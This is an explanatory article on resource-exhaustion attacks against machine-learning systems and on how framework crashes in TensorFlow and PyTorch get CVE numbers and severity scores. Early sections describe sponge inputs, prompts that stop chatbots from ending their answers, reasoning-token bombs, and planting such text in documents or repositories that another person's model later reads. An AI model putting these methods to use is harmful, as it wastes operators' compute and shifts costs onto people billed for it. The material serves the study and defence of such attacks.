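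Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token adds computation. In one of the paper's examples, the word "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters but only four tokens. A single typing error raises that to seven, because the model's dictionary no longer contains the pieces. A string of the same length with a slash after every letter becomes 16 tokens. Translation models also run once for each token they output, until they produce a marker that ends the text. The work grows roughly with the number of input tokens multiplied by the number of output tokens.

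Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding, to find texts that take a model a lot of time or energy to process. The algorithm started with a pool of random texts, typically 1,000, and estimated or measured the time or energy each one required. It kept the tenth that required the most, joined the left part of one text to the right part of another, changed some words at random and repeated the process. An attacker with a copy of the model could estimate the time or energy from the number of operations, and anyone else could time the replies or measure the energy used.

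The table gives some of their results on a graphics card for attackers with a copy of the model. Each figure is a multiple of the value for ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
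| English to French (WMT14) | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German (WMT18) | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| English to Russian (WMT19) | 2.8× | 26.4× | 22.9× |

For CoLA, which needs only one label per sentence, the search did little better than random text. For German and Russian translation it did far better, because it could find inputs with very long translations. Sponges were less effective on models they had not been made for. Texts that made one English–German translator 43 times slower on the graphics card slowed three others by factors of only 1.6 to 3.3.

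Shumailov and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its model. They sent 50-character texts one at a time and bred new texts from the slowest ones for 50 rounds, in four runs. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some replies contained thousands of characters. The paper reports this as a 6,000-fold slowdown, but the ratio is so large mainly because the baseline was very fast, and the six seconds are easier to interpret. The experiments took about 200,000 queries, which a strict rate limit would have slowed down. The researchers did not measure whether other customers had to wait. Azure accepted texts of up to 10,000 characters, so an attacker could have sent much longer texts than those tested.

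Images offered less room for attack. Many image models replace negative intermediate results with zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge image produces fewer zeros, so the chip skips fewer multiplications. At worst, the chip has to do all of them. If it normally skips 40%, that is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as many as usual. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes a much quicker way to make such images, using uniform surfaces instead of a long search. The attack still works only on hardware that skips zeros, and ordinary graphics cards generally do not skip arbitrary ones, according to Gu, Gao and colleagues in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

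### Prompts that force very long outputs

Today's chatbots also write one token at a time until they produce an end marker, and their answers can be much longer than a translation. An attacker can exploit this by making the end marker unlikely. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) compares attacks that put a crafted prefix before the request to interfere with stopping. Some earlier attacks needed access to the model's internal calculations to find such text, but this benchmark covers attackers who see only the replies.

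Prompts in ordinary language can have the same effect. *BenchOverflow* (2026) collects examples such as "list every X" or a request to add details to every entry in a list. The answers can be extremely long, and a careless user can trigger them as well as an attacker. A filter for strange strings of characters would let these prompts through.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives attackers another way to increase the model's work. Gu and colleagues cite a report of a single harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) argues that the prompt should also be short, since an attack is most efficient when a small input causes a large output. A 50-token prompt with a 20,000-token answer has an output-to-input ratio of 400. If the attacker needs a 5,000-token prompt to get the same answer, the ratio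 is only 4, and the long prompt is easier to block.

On a service that charges by the token, however, attackers pay for their own long answers. The attack makes more sense on a free or flat-rate service, or when somebody else gets the bill. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes several ways an attacker could make somebody else pay. An attacker might plant the text in a document or code repository that another person's model later reads, or an untrustworthy company might alter requests before passing them on to the model. The person paying for the model would see only an unexpectedly large bill and slow replies.

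### Where ordinary cost becomes a flaw

Shumailov and colleagues call it a vulnerability when inputs of equal size use different amounts of computing resources. Gu and colleagues compare these attacks to older ones on regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Matching some patterns against certain short strings takes an extremely long time, and an attacker can send such a string to a website that uses one of these patterns. Limits on the number and size of requests do not help, because one small request is enough.

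The comparison works less well for a prompt like "list every X". A slow regular expression wastes time on a search that a better program could finish quickly, but a language model that writes a long list on request is doing what the user asked, and no line of code is obviously wrong. The same applies to tiling a tensor to 8 GB. A scientist may need that tensor, and the framework can't determine how much memory is reasonable. By contrast, the memory that StringNGrams uses with a padding width of −5 serves no purpose, so the kernel can reject that argument without inconveniencing anyone.

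This suggests that the framework should reject meaningless arguments and return errors for requests it cannot satisfy, while the service's operator should decide how much work an untrusted user may demand, because only the operator knows the machine and the customers. A chatbot with no limit on output length could then count as a flawed service even if the framework has no defects. The projects' own policies on resource use may divide responsibility differently.

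Gu and colleagues point out that whether extra processing time leads to an outage also depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a model takes 10 of the 100 milliseconds that a system needs to respond. An attack that makes the model ten times slower raises the total to 190 milliseconds. Someone using a translation app would hardly notice, but a vehicle controller with a 150-millisecond deadline would miss it. On a server that handles one request at a time, a six-second request takes as long as 60 requests of a tenth of a second, and every request behind it has to wait.

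A limit helps only if it applies before the step that takes the most computation. Object detectors, for example, first propose many boxes around possible objects, then compare them to remove duplicates. Comparing every pair takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 boxes but 50 million for 10,000. Limiting the final output to 100 boxes doesn't reduce this work, because the program has already done it. Limiting the number of boxes compared does bound the work, but the detector might then discard a real pedestrian on a crowded street. Similarly, a limit on a chatbot's output can cut off a long answer that somebody wanted.

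## How a crash becomes a CVE record

Before a crash gets a CVE record, somebody has to decide that it is a vulnerability, and somebody else usually decides how serious it is. For CVE-2021-29550, the division by zero in FractionalAvgPool, most of this happened within three months:

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| 13 May | TensorFlow 2.5.0 comes out with the fix |
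| 14 May | The CVE record becomes public, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds an entry about an hour later |
| 18 May | NVD adds its own severity score, and GitHub reviews the advisory for its database |
| 21 May | The advisory appears in GitHub's database |
| 15 June | TensorFlow releases the fix for versions 2.1 to 2.4 |

The dates are in GCVE's copy of the CVE record, CERN's list of TensorFlow releases, and OSV's *GHSA-f78g-q7r4-9wcv* (2021), which reproduces GitHub's advisory.

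### From a private email to a public record

Under TensorFlow's security policy, anyone who finds a security flaw should email a small security team, explaining how to reproduce the flaw, who could exploit it and what that person would gain. The team confirms the flaw, decides how severe it is, drafts an advisory and fixes the code. If possible, it also fixes other releases up to a year old.

Ying Wang and Yakun Zhang of Baidu X-Team found this flaw, but the advisory does not give the date of their report. The March date doesn't establish when they reported it, because GitHub may have reserved the CVE number before it knew which flaw would get it. The notes for TensorFlow's *Release 2.1.4* list 108 TensorFlow flaws numbered consecutively from CVE-2021-29512 to CVE-2021-29619, which looks like a block reserved in advance.

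GitHub is a CNA, an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers. Developers who draft a private advisory on GitHub can request a CVE number there, and GitHub's staff review the request. The description in the public record is then largely the developers' own text, as it was here.

Under TensorFlow's policy, which is undated and may have been different in 2021, the developers publish the advisory together with the patch releases. This time they published the advisory first, and it included the short program that crashes TensorFlow. On 18 May, NVD tagged the link to the advisory as "Exploit", according to the change history on OpenCVE, a website that tracks CVE records. Users of version 2.4 waited another four weeks for the fix in 2.4.2.

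Users could have moved to 2.5.0 immediately, but upgrades can break other things. In the forum thread where TensorFlow (2021) announced the release, a user warned that 2.5.0 could not use the graphics cards on Colab, Google's notebook service. That problem lasted until 25 May. The four-week wait for the patch releases probably did little harm in the case of FractionalAvgPool, but the same releases also fixed out-of-bounds writes, and four weeks is a long time to leave those unpatched.

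People still on TensorFlow 1 got no fix. OSV lists versions back to 0.12.0 as affected, and CERN's list has no version 1 release after January 2021.

### What nobody has to check

TensorFlow's team decided that the crash was a vulnerability, GitHub accepted the request for a CVE number, and NVD's analysts chose a severity score. None of them had to find a real application in which an outsider could set the pooling ratio or submit an image one pixel high. Under the policy, finders should describe an attack scenario, but the published advisory mentions only "an attacker".

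NVD does not need to run the code either. According to a note on NVD's *CVE-2021-29550 Detail*, its analysts work from publicly available information, which in practice means the advisory and the fix. Nobody seems to have established when the mistake entered the code. OSV lists the first affected version as unknown and counts every release before the fix as affected.

Companies and volunteers who distribute software then make their own assessments. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, classes its product as not affected. Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29550 log* lists the flaw in a group of TensorFlow flaws rated "Critical". That rating applies to the whole group, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a rating of this flaw alone.

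### How CVSS scores a crash

Three fields in a CVSS score matter most for a crash. The attack route is "network" if the attacker can reach the flaw from another machine and "local" if they need access to the affected machine. The privileges field is "none" if the attacker needs no account beforehand, "low" if they need an ordinary one and "high" if they need an administrator's. The availability field is "high" for a complete loss of service and "low" for reduced performance or interruptions.

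Version 3.1 of CVSS gives each answer a weight. If the damage stays within the vulnerable program and affects only availability, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × availability

score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to the next tenth

If the attacker in the FractionalAvgPool case is a student with an ordinary account on a shared machine, the CVSS weights are 0.55 for local access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.62 for low privileges, 0.85 for needing no action from anyone else, and 0.56 for high availability impact.

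8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.56 = 1.83 + 3.60 = 5.43, so the score is 5.5 (medium)

If the attacker is instead an anonymous person on the internet, the weights for the attack route and the required privileges both rise to 0.85, and everything else stays the same.

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 + 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.48, so the score is 7.5 (high)

The bug is the same in both calculations. The second attacker exists only if some public service runs a model with fractional pooling and either passes on tiny images without resizing them or lets strangers choose the ratio. The CVSS user guide advises scoring a flaw in a library for the "reasonable worst case" of how programs use it. This is sensible for a library that decodes images, since many programs feed it files from strangers, but it's hard to say what the reasonable worst case is for an obscure TensorFlow operation.

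### One kind of crash, many scores

GitHub gave CVE-2021-29550 a score of 2.5, and NVD gave it 5.5. Both assumed an attacker with local access and low privileges. Unlike NVD, GitHub rated the attack complexity high and the impact on availability low. The high complexity rating is hard to defend, because the program in the advisory needs no luck or special timing. The low availability rating makes more sense if the operator can simply restart the process.

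OSV also lists a score of 2.0 under the newer CVSS 4.0. Attack complexity is low in that rating, but a new field records that the attack depends on some condition in the target system. NVD's score under the older CVSS 2 was 2.1.

The scores differ even more across similar flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE-2022-21735*, which covers an almost identical flaw in FractionalMaxPool, has the same label for division by zero. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3134* (2026) gives that flaw 6.5 because this time the scorer assumed an attack over a network. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3375* (2026) gives the CHECK failure in FractionalMaxPoolGrad 5.9, and Ecosyste.ms lists CVE-2023-25669, a TensorFlow flaw from 2023, at 7.5.

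| Flaw | Route | Privileges | Complexity | Availability impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FractionalAvgPool, scored by GitHub | local | low | high | low | 2.5 |
| FractionalAvgPool, scored by NVD | local | low | low | high | 5.5 |
| FractionalMaxPoolGrad | network | none | high | high | 5.9 |
| FractionalMaxPool | network | low | low | high | 6.5 |
| CVE-2023-25669 | network | none | low | high | 7.5 |

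All five scores are based on the assumption that the attacker can neither read nor change data. Some other scores are harder to explain, such as the 7.8 that Checkmarx's *Divide By Zero* lists for TensorFlow Lite's division by a stride of zero, with a local attack route. A local attack that only stops a program cannot score that high under version 3.1, so whoever chose the score must have also assumed a threat to data, although the description mentions none.

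The assumed attacker also changed over time. vuln.today's *Tensorflow* page lists 24 CVE records from May 2022, 22 of which score 5.5. Of 20 records from 16 September 2022, 17 score 7.5, and the page describes them as remotely exploitable without a login. Most records in both groups are labelled "Denial Of Service". TensorFlow did not become easier to reach over that summer, but the page marks the 5.5s "This Month" and the 7.5s "This Week", so an administrator who followed these labels would have treated the September crashes as more urgent than those from May.

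### Numbers that the maintainers did not request

TensorFlow's developers took part in every step up to the publication of CVE-2021-29550, but a CVE record can also appear without any involvement from the software's maintainers.

If someone posts a crash on a project's public bug tracker instead of emailing its security team, that person or any reader of the post can ask a CNA outside the project for a CVE ID. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA whose scope best fits the product normally gets the first chance to assign one. If there is no such CNA, or it doesn't respond, another CNA may assign the ID without the maintainers' agreement. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, assigned an ID to a PyTorch crash this way, and the record is now tagged "disputed".

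Letting people other than the maintainers request numbers prevents a company from keeping an embarrassing flaw out of the catalogue by refusing to ask, and it allows flaws in abandoned projects to get numbers. But the outside CNA may know little more than the bug report contains. It can repeat the program that causes the crash, but it may not know which inputs the maintainers promise to handle safely.

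Some CNAs act as a last resort for products that no other CNA covers. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on 30 July, Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that these CNAs sometimes have to decide on incomplete technical information, and that they depend on suppliers who may be too busy to confirm a finding in time. He also said that AI tools add to the problem by finding flaws in abandoned projects and in components that nobody clearly owns. If the responsible organisation turns up later, the CNA may have to hand over the record.

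Maintainers who object to a record first contact the CNA that issued it, and can then appeal to the organisation above that CNA in the programme. The CNA can reject the record, which withdraws the number but leaves a public note that it existed. If the disagreement continues, the record can remain valid with a "disputed" tag, which indicates that someone contests whether the flaw is a vulnerability but does not resolve the dispute.

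The tag field for CVE-2021-29550 is empty, as expected for a flaw that the developers announced themselves. An empty field is generally weak evidence that a maintainer agrees with a record, because the maintainer may not know about the record or may not think it worth disputing. The tag also does little for users whose security scanner checks only product names and version numbers, because the scanner will flag the software anyway.

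### Old flaws under new numbers

Several other databases copy CVE records and assign their own identifiers. Corgea's *Division by zero in optimized pooling implementations in TFLite* lists six identifiers for one flaw: the CVE number, one from GitHub, one beginning with BIT and three beginning with PYSEC.

PYSEC numbers come from a database that the Python Packaging Authority, a group of volunteers, keeps for Python software. The database lists each package separately, and Google distributed TensorFlow as `tensorflow`, `tensorflow-cpu` and `tensorflow-gpu`, so one flaw could receive three numbers. The FractionalAvgPool flaw was already in this database in 2021, and OSV's *PYSEC-2021-478* (2021) is its entry for `tensorflow-cpu`.

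In July 2026, TensorFlow flaws from 2022 appeared under new PYSEC numbers. The division by zero in FractionalMaxPool, which the developers had fixed in February 2022, became PYSEC-2026-3134 on 9 July. On the same day, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3230* (2026) covered a set of CHECK failures, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3242* (2026) covered a division by zero in the code that estimates how much computation a convolution needs. The three records were published within about three seconds of one another, almost certainly by an automated import. The CHECK failure in FractionalMaxPoolGrad followed four days later.

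An import also carries over old inconsistencies. For example, the entry PYSEC-2026-3242 lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 6.5 that assumes an attack over a network and a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.8 that assumes a local attack.

AVID, a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, also lists older flaws. One is a TensorFlow division by zero from 2021, CVE-2021-29554, listed as AVID-2026-R0760 (AVID, 2026). AVID says it included the flaw because it can cause a denial of service in a framework used to build AI systems. The entry keeps the original date, 14 May 2021, and score, 2.5.

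These copies are useful to people whose tools read only one database. But someone who counts identifiers by the year in their names would conclude that TensorFlow had many new flaws in the summer of 2026, although the affected versions were more than four years old. Counting carefully requires matching the identifiers that refer to the same flaw and using the date of the original advisory.

### The CVE system in 2026

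In May 2021, when the FractionalAvgPool record came out, the CVE Program published 1,448 records. In November 2026 it published 17,223, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), up from 3,009 in November 2025. The monthly figures for 2026 add up to 109,348 by 5 December, more than twice the 47,801 for all of 2025.

Few people expected this even in the spring. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (jgamblin, 2026) used data up to the end of April to project 65,632 records for the whole year, but the programme passed that total in September. At the time of the forecast, flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of new records.

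AI is the most likely cause of much of the later increase. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could search for vulnerabilities on its own. According to Epoch AI, the company said by 22 May that people had used it to find more than ten thousand serious bugs, many of them still unpublished. The monthly number of CVE records then rose every month from May to November. However, the records do not reliably show how each flaw was found, so the exact share due to AI is unknown. The number of CNAs has also grown, and a single CNA can change the totals. For example, after Linux became a CNA in 2024, it began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of ordinary bug fixes.

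Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE records in 2026 by early August. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that inaccurate AI-generated reports flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year. Since then most reports have been valid, but the wrong ones have become harder to recognise. Checking them can take so long that a maintainer may decide, "OK, this looks valid enough. I'm just going to fix it." This is a reasonable way to save time on a missing check in a TensorFlow kernel, since the fix is a few lines long. However, a bug can then get a fix, and perhaps a CVE number, without anyone establishing that it endangers someone.

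Speakers at the CVE Program's forum in July had similar complaints about duplicates, invented findings and very long reports. Ken Williams of the chip and software company Broadcom said that organisations sometimes find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outside months later. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to the alarm over the totals, arguing that CVE exists to name flaws and that a longer list does not by itself mean more danger.

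The CVE programme has more than 530 CNAs. It recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so they can assign CVE numbers to flaws their models find in certain software. CISA, which oversees the programme, says the programme's finances are sound again after its contract nearly ran out in April 2025. Katie Noble, a board member who works for Intel, doubts that the programme can keep up.

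NIST, which runs NVD, has stopped trying to analyse every CVE record. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that its staff had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but had still fallen behind. Harold Booth of NIST put the backlog at more than 30,000, according to a report that longform.social (2026) reposted. NIST moved the backlogged records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

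New records still get an NVD entry, but analysts now give priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and to flaws in software that the US government uses or in other critical software. Anyone can request an analysis of another flaw by email. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has supplied one. If GitHub published the FractionalAvgPool record today with its score of 2.5, NVD would probably not add a 5.5.

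## What the projects themselves count as a vulnerability

TensorFlow's developers have published two different definitions of a vulnerability. The division by zero in FractionalAvgPool clearly counts as one under their earlier security policy, but under the current policy it would probably count only if a small image crashed a harmless model that someone might realistically deploy.

### TensorFlow's earlier rule: every unclean exit

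In the earlier version of their policy, TensorFlow's developers treat models as programs. A model may write files, send data over a network, loop forever or run out of memory, and they count this as a vulnerability only if it falls outside what the operation is supposed to do. FileWriter is supposed to write files, so doing so is not a vulnerability, but a MatMul that let somebody run arbitrary code would be one, because MatMul is only supposed to multiply matrices.

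The developers apply this to a `tf.tile` call that requests more memory than the machine has. If TensorFlow raises a Python exception, it has behaved correctly, and any service that goes down because it doesn't handle the exception is at fault. The flaw is in TensorFlow if the call causes it to access memory it does not own or "terminate in an unclean way".

Under this rule, a failed CHECK, an integer division by zero on an x86 processor and a null pointer dereference qualify because they end the process without an exception. An error from `OP_REQUIRES` does not qualify. The rule also gives sensible results for hangs. A While operation whose condition is always true does not qualify, because it does what its author specified, but a deadlock between two functions on TensorFlow's own lock does.

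The rule leaves out the attacker. The same policy includes a request for finders to describe an attack scenario, but a crash satisfies the general rule whatever the scenario is. A five-line program that crashes the process therefore demonstrates a vulnerability, even if only the computer's owner could run it.

### TensorFlow's current rule: only the uses it calls safe

Under TensorFlow's current policy, a flaw is a vulnerability only if it occurs in a use of the framework that the developers list as safe. Running an untrusted model outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) is not on the list, so a flaw that needs a specially built model does not count.

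Memory corruption counts as a vulnerability only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through "production-grade, benign models", meaning models that somebody might deploy and that were made without harmful intent. The developers ask finders to demonstrate the exploit on one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes on TensorFlow Hub. Such a demonstration takes far more work than writing a program that crashes.

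The policy covers denial of service in a passage about servers that run models from several customers. The developers acknowledge that one model can bring down the whole server, but they do not treat this as a vulnerability. They argue that models can exhaust resources in many ways and that operators have remedies, such as rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server.

That passage does not cover harmful data given to a harmless model, so the answer has to come from the list of safe uses. The list includes processing untrusted data in eight formats: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, CSV, protocol buffers and two raw formats. A crash caused by a PNG file in an ordinary image classifier would therefore seem to count as a vulnerability. The list omits JPEG, the most common format for photographs, and the developers advise users to handle all unlisted formats in a sandbox. The maker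 of an app that identifies plants from JPEG photos could easily overlook this.

Eager mode skips the checks in the shape functions, including checks on the shapes of inputs, which an attacker can sometimes choose without controlling the model. In the policy, the developers overlook this case when they argue that the risk is low because an attacker would need to control the model. They do advise against serving models in eager mode, which reduces the problem for operators who follow the advice.

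### When the rule changed

Neither version of the policy is dated, but several events suggest that the developers' practice began to change during 2023. The newest entry in TensorFlow's advisory index is TFSA-2023-020.

The history of CVE-2023-33976 fits this timing. The function `upper_bound` crashed when it received a tensor that was not two-dimensional, and TensorFlow's developers fixed it on 30 May 2023. *Safety CLI Team Uncovers Unpublished Vulnerability in TensorFlow* (Birney, 2025) reports that the flaw already had a reserved CVE number, but the record stayed unpublished until July 2024. Analysts at Safety, a security company, had noticed the fix in the release notes and asked the maintainers about it. The record came out more than a year after the fix, whereas the one for FractionalAvgPool came out one day after the release that fixed that flaw, though somebody may simply have forgotten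 to publish this one.

Reports on huntr, a website that pays people for finding flaws in software, also fared badly. Huntr's *tensorflow / tensorflow* page lists a floating-point exception in FixedUnigramCandidateSampler as "not applicable", dated 31 March 2023. Two more, in BatchMatMul and `max_pool3d`, were marked "informative" in February and April 2024. In October 2024, a floating-point exception in TensorFlow's graph optimiser and an out-of-bounds read were both marked "spam". Some of these reports may have been duplicates or badly written, so the labels alone do not prove that a new rule was being applied. But two years earlier, a report about an insecure temporary file had earned its finder $75 and a CVE number.

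The developers explain in the policy why they exclude untrusted models, but not what prompted them to rewrite the definition. An obvious guess is the workload, since they had published more than 400 advisories, and each needed a confirmation, a fix and often patches for several old releases.

### PyTorch's broader exclusion

PyTorch's developers never adopted a rule like TensorFlow's earlier one. The policy shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 has a section of advice called "Using Pytorch Securely", which covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy and distributed computing. According to the section's opening, none of these topics count as vulnerabilities.

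Taken literally, this excludes even a photo that crashes a server, since untrusted inputs are on the list. The developers probably did not mean that. In the same section they tell people who accept untrusted inputs to install the latest security patches, which would not exist if such flaws never counted. They also invite anyone who thinks they have found a vulnerability to report it. Someone who finds an input that crashes PyTorch cannot tell from the policy how the developers will classify it.

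*SkipFuzz*, a tool that generates test inputs for TensorFlow and PyTorch, found previously unknown crashes in both. TensorFlow's developers had given 13 of them CVE numbers by the time the *SkipFuzz* paper appeared in 2022. PyTorch's developers, according to the paper, did not assign CVE numbers to potential security weaknesses at all. This difference made PyTorch look much safer than TensorFlow to anyone comparing their CVE records in 2022.

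Since then, people outside the project have numbered some of PyTorch's crashes themselves.

### CVE-2025-2953: a stride of zero

On 16 March 2025, a user called Default436352 sent the vulnerability database VulDB a short program and a link to a PyTorch bug report. VulDB's *pytorch PyTorch version* (2025) reproduces the program, which makes a tensor of random numbers 32 pixels high and wide, converts it to the memory layout of MKL-DNN, Intel's library of fast routines for processors, and applies max pooling with windows three pixels wide and a stride of zero. Pooling code normally works out how many windows fit by subtracting the window's width from the image's and dividing by the stride. Here that means dividing 32 − 3 = 29 by zero, and the process ends with SIGFPE.

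VulDB accepted the submission 13 days later and created its entry within five minutes. The CVE record appeared in NVD the next day. NVD's *CVE-2025-2953 Detail* now carries the tag "Disputed". According to its description, the existence of the vulnerability is in doubt because PyTorch's security policy warns against unknown models. The page links to the relevant part of the policy.

Other parts of the record are less careful. The weakness is classified as CWE-404, improper release of a resource, although the program shows a division by zero, which is CWE-369. NVD lists only one affected build, 2.6.0+cu124. The suffix refers to Nvidia's software for graphics cards, which the crashing code does not use, so the finder probably happened to have that build installed. VulDB's *PyTorch 2.6.0+cu124 torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d denial of service* attributes the crash to "an unknown input", though the submission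 gives the exact call. The VulDB entry also suggests that users might replace PyTorch with another product.

The flaw received modest severity scores. VulDB gave it 3.3 under CVSS 3 and 4.8 under CVSS 4.0, and NVD gave it 5.5. All three scores are based on the reasonable assumption that an attacker needs local access.

TensorFlow Lite had almost the same flaw in 2021. Its pooling code also divided by a stride of zero. TensorFlow's developers announced the flaw themselves as CVE-2021-29586, and nobody disputed it. An attacker needed much the same access in both cases, because only someone who writes the program or supplies the model can choose the stride.

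A dispute tag does little to stop a record from spreading. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025) copied CVE-2025-2953 into the database for Python packages, including the doubts about it. The security scanner Nessus added a check for it under the title of a security update for Azure Linux, Microsoft's version of Linux. Debian (2026), a volunteer project that distributes Linux, listed it among the flaws fixed in its package of PyTorch 2.9.0. But its security tracker still marks every version it covers as vulnerable, so Debian's own records conflict on whether a fix exists.

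### CVE-2025-55551 to 55560: compiler errors as remote attacks

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time. To make the model faster, a developer can compile it with Inductor, which combines operations and generates new code for them. TensorFlow has a similar compiler, XLA. A compiled model should give the same results as the original, so compiler bugs are fairly easy to detect.

In *May the Feedback Be with You!*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this to test both frameworks. Their tool, FUEL, uses one language model to write small machine-learning models and another to analyse what happens when they run. FUEL runs each model with and without the compiler, a comparison that involves no attacker. If only one version fails, or the two results differ by more than a small tolerance, it has probably found a bug.

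Fourteen of the bugs received CVE numbers. On GitHub, shaoyuyoung (2025), the account of the paper's first author Shaoyu Yang, posted the completed forms for nine of them under a title that consists of the nine numbers. (Number 55555 is not among them.)

| CVE number | Framework | What triggers it | What goes wrong | Impact on the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-55551 | PyTorch | `linalg.lu` with a slice | type error | denial of service |
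| 2025-55552 | PyTorch | `rot90` with `randn_like` | incorrect calculation | wrong result |
| 2025-55553 | PyTorch | `random_` | syntax error | denial of service |
| 2025-55554 | PyTorch | `nan_to_num`, then conversion to integers | integer overflow | wrong result |
| 2025-55556 | TensorFlow | an Embedding layer | random output | wrong result |
| 2025-55557 | PyTorch | `cummin` | name error | denial of service |
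| 2025-55558 | PyTorch | a convolution and three other steps | buffer overflow | denial of service |
| 2025-55559 | TensorFlow | a convolution with `padding='valid'` | runtime error | denial of service |
| 2025-55560 | PyTorch | conversion to a sparse tensor and back | "not implemented" error | denial of service |

All nine forms give the attack type as "Remote". In eight, a "hacker" asks someone to compile a particular model. In the ninth, the hacker asks for a convolution's padding to be changed to a value that is already the default in Keras, the TensorFlow interface that provides this layer.

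In Python, a name error means that a program has used an undefined name. In CVE-2025-55557, the compiler raises one when the model contains `cummin`, which computes a running minimum. A name error is an ordinary exception, so a program can catch it, keep running, and use the model without the compiler. Even TensorFlow's earlier policy, the most generous of the three, would treat this as a clean exit. The same is true of type errors, runtime errors and "not implemented" errors, provided they reach the program as exceptions.

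The failure would also be hard to use against a running service. A model that cannot compile will normally fail the first time a developer tries it, before the service goes online. However, PyTorch may recompile a model when an input arrives with a new shape, so someone who sends such an input might trigger an error that earlier shapes did not. None of the nine forms describes such a case.

The buffer overflow, a type of out-of-bounds access, deserves more caution. The form mentions only denial of service, and the PyTorch developers have fixed the bug, but this is the only one of the nine records where the fault itself might justify the security label.

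The three wrong results are a separate case, because a model that quietly gives wrong answers can do more damage than one that crashes. A core PyTorch developer told Yang and colleagues, "Silent incorrectness is always a high priority!" Several of the forms include such a priority label as supporting information. But developers use the label to decide what to fix first. A bug can be urgent without giving anyone an advantage over anyone else, and here everybody who compiles the affected model gets the wrong answer.

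The closest thing to an attack here is CVE-2025-55554, in which the calculation goes wrong when the input contains infinity. Someone who can submit raw numbers could include an infinity on purpose, but they would normally spoil only their own result.

These distinctions disappeared in the databases. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-55560* (2025) lists the "not implemented" error with a score of 7.5, the same as a flaw that lets an anonymous user shut down a public server. Yang and colleagues report that seven of their 14 records have this score. Red Hat's analysts disagreed and rated that flaw low in *CVE-2025-55560 torch* (2025), although they rated the name error medium in *CVE-2025-55557 torch* (2025). stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library* lists the random output of CVE-2025-55556 under "Embedded Malicious Code", a category for code deliberately hidden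 in a product.

The bugs were real. PyTorch's developers confirmed 87 of the 98 that Yang and colleagues reported and had fixed 53 by the time of the paper. The reports were plainly useful as bug reports, but problems arose when such bugs were filed as security vulnerabilities.

### The case for announcing every crash

A library's developers cannot know where it will run. A convolution kernel may run in a student's notebook, a hospital scanner or a public web service, and perhaps only the web service accepts files from strangers. Developers who disclose a crash only when they can imagine an attacker exploiting it are guessing about systems they have never seen.

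TensorFlow's developers once made a similar argument. An advisory that GitLab reproduces covers Convolution3DTranspose, a layer that enlarges three-dimensional data such as medical scans. The example program builds a model from this layer and crashes when it passes the model a tensor of shape [1, 32, 32, 0, 3], which contains no numbers because one dimension is zero. According to the advisory, the layer is very common, and companies could offer such models as cloud services, where the crash would become a denial-of-service attack. The attacker would need to control only the shape of the input.

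The current rule also makes some real flaws hard to prove. A finder has to demonstrate memory corruption on a model that Alphabet publishes, but many models in commercial use are private. If a bank's fraud detector uses an unusual operation that no public model contains, an outsider cannot show that a flaw in that operation matters, and the bank may never learn about it.

It is also hard to tell from a crash how serious a flaw is. The division by zero that ends a process on an x86 server returns zero on an Arm phone, where later code may use that zero as a position in memory. An expert might need days to rule this out, while adding the missing check takes minutes. On this view, projects should fix and announce every unclean exit and let operators decide whether it affects them. Users of `upper_bound` could not make that decision for more than a year because nobody had told them about the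 flaw.

### The case against

Anyone who controls the model can already run code through it. In most cases, someone who can crash the program by setting a stride to zero can also make it delete files, so the crash gives them nothing new and fixing it protects nobody. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as something an attacker can exploit to cause harm. The term stops being meaningful if it includes crashes caused by an attacker who could do the same harm, and worse, with documented features.

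CVE records also take up other people's time. When CVE-2025-55551 came out, somebody at Debian opened *Bug#1116537* (2025) with the severity "important", and Red Hat opened tracking entries for other records in the group. According to vuln.today, 225 Python packages depend on PyTorch. Users of any of them may get a scanner warning and have to find out whether it concerns them, even when the flaw is a harmless name error.

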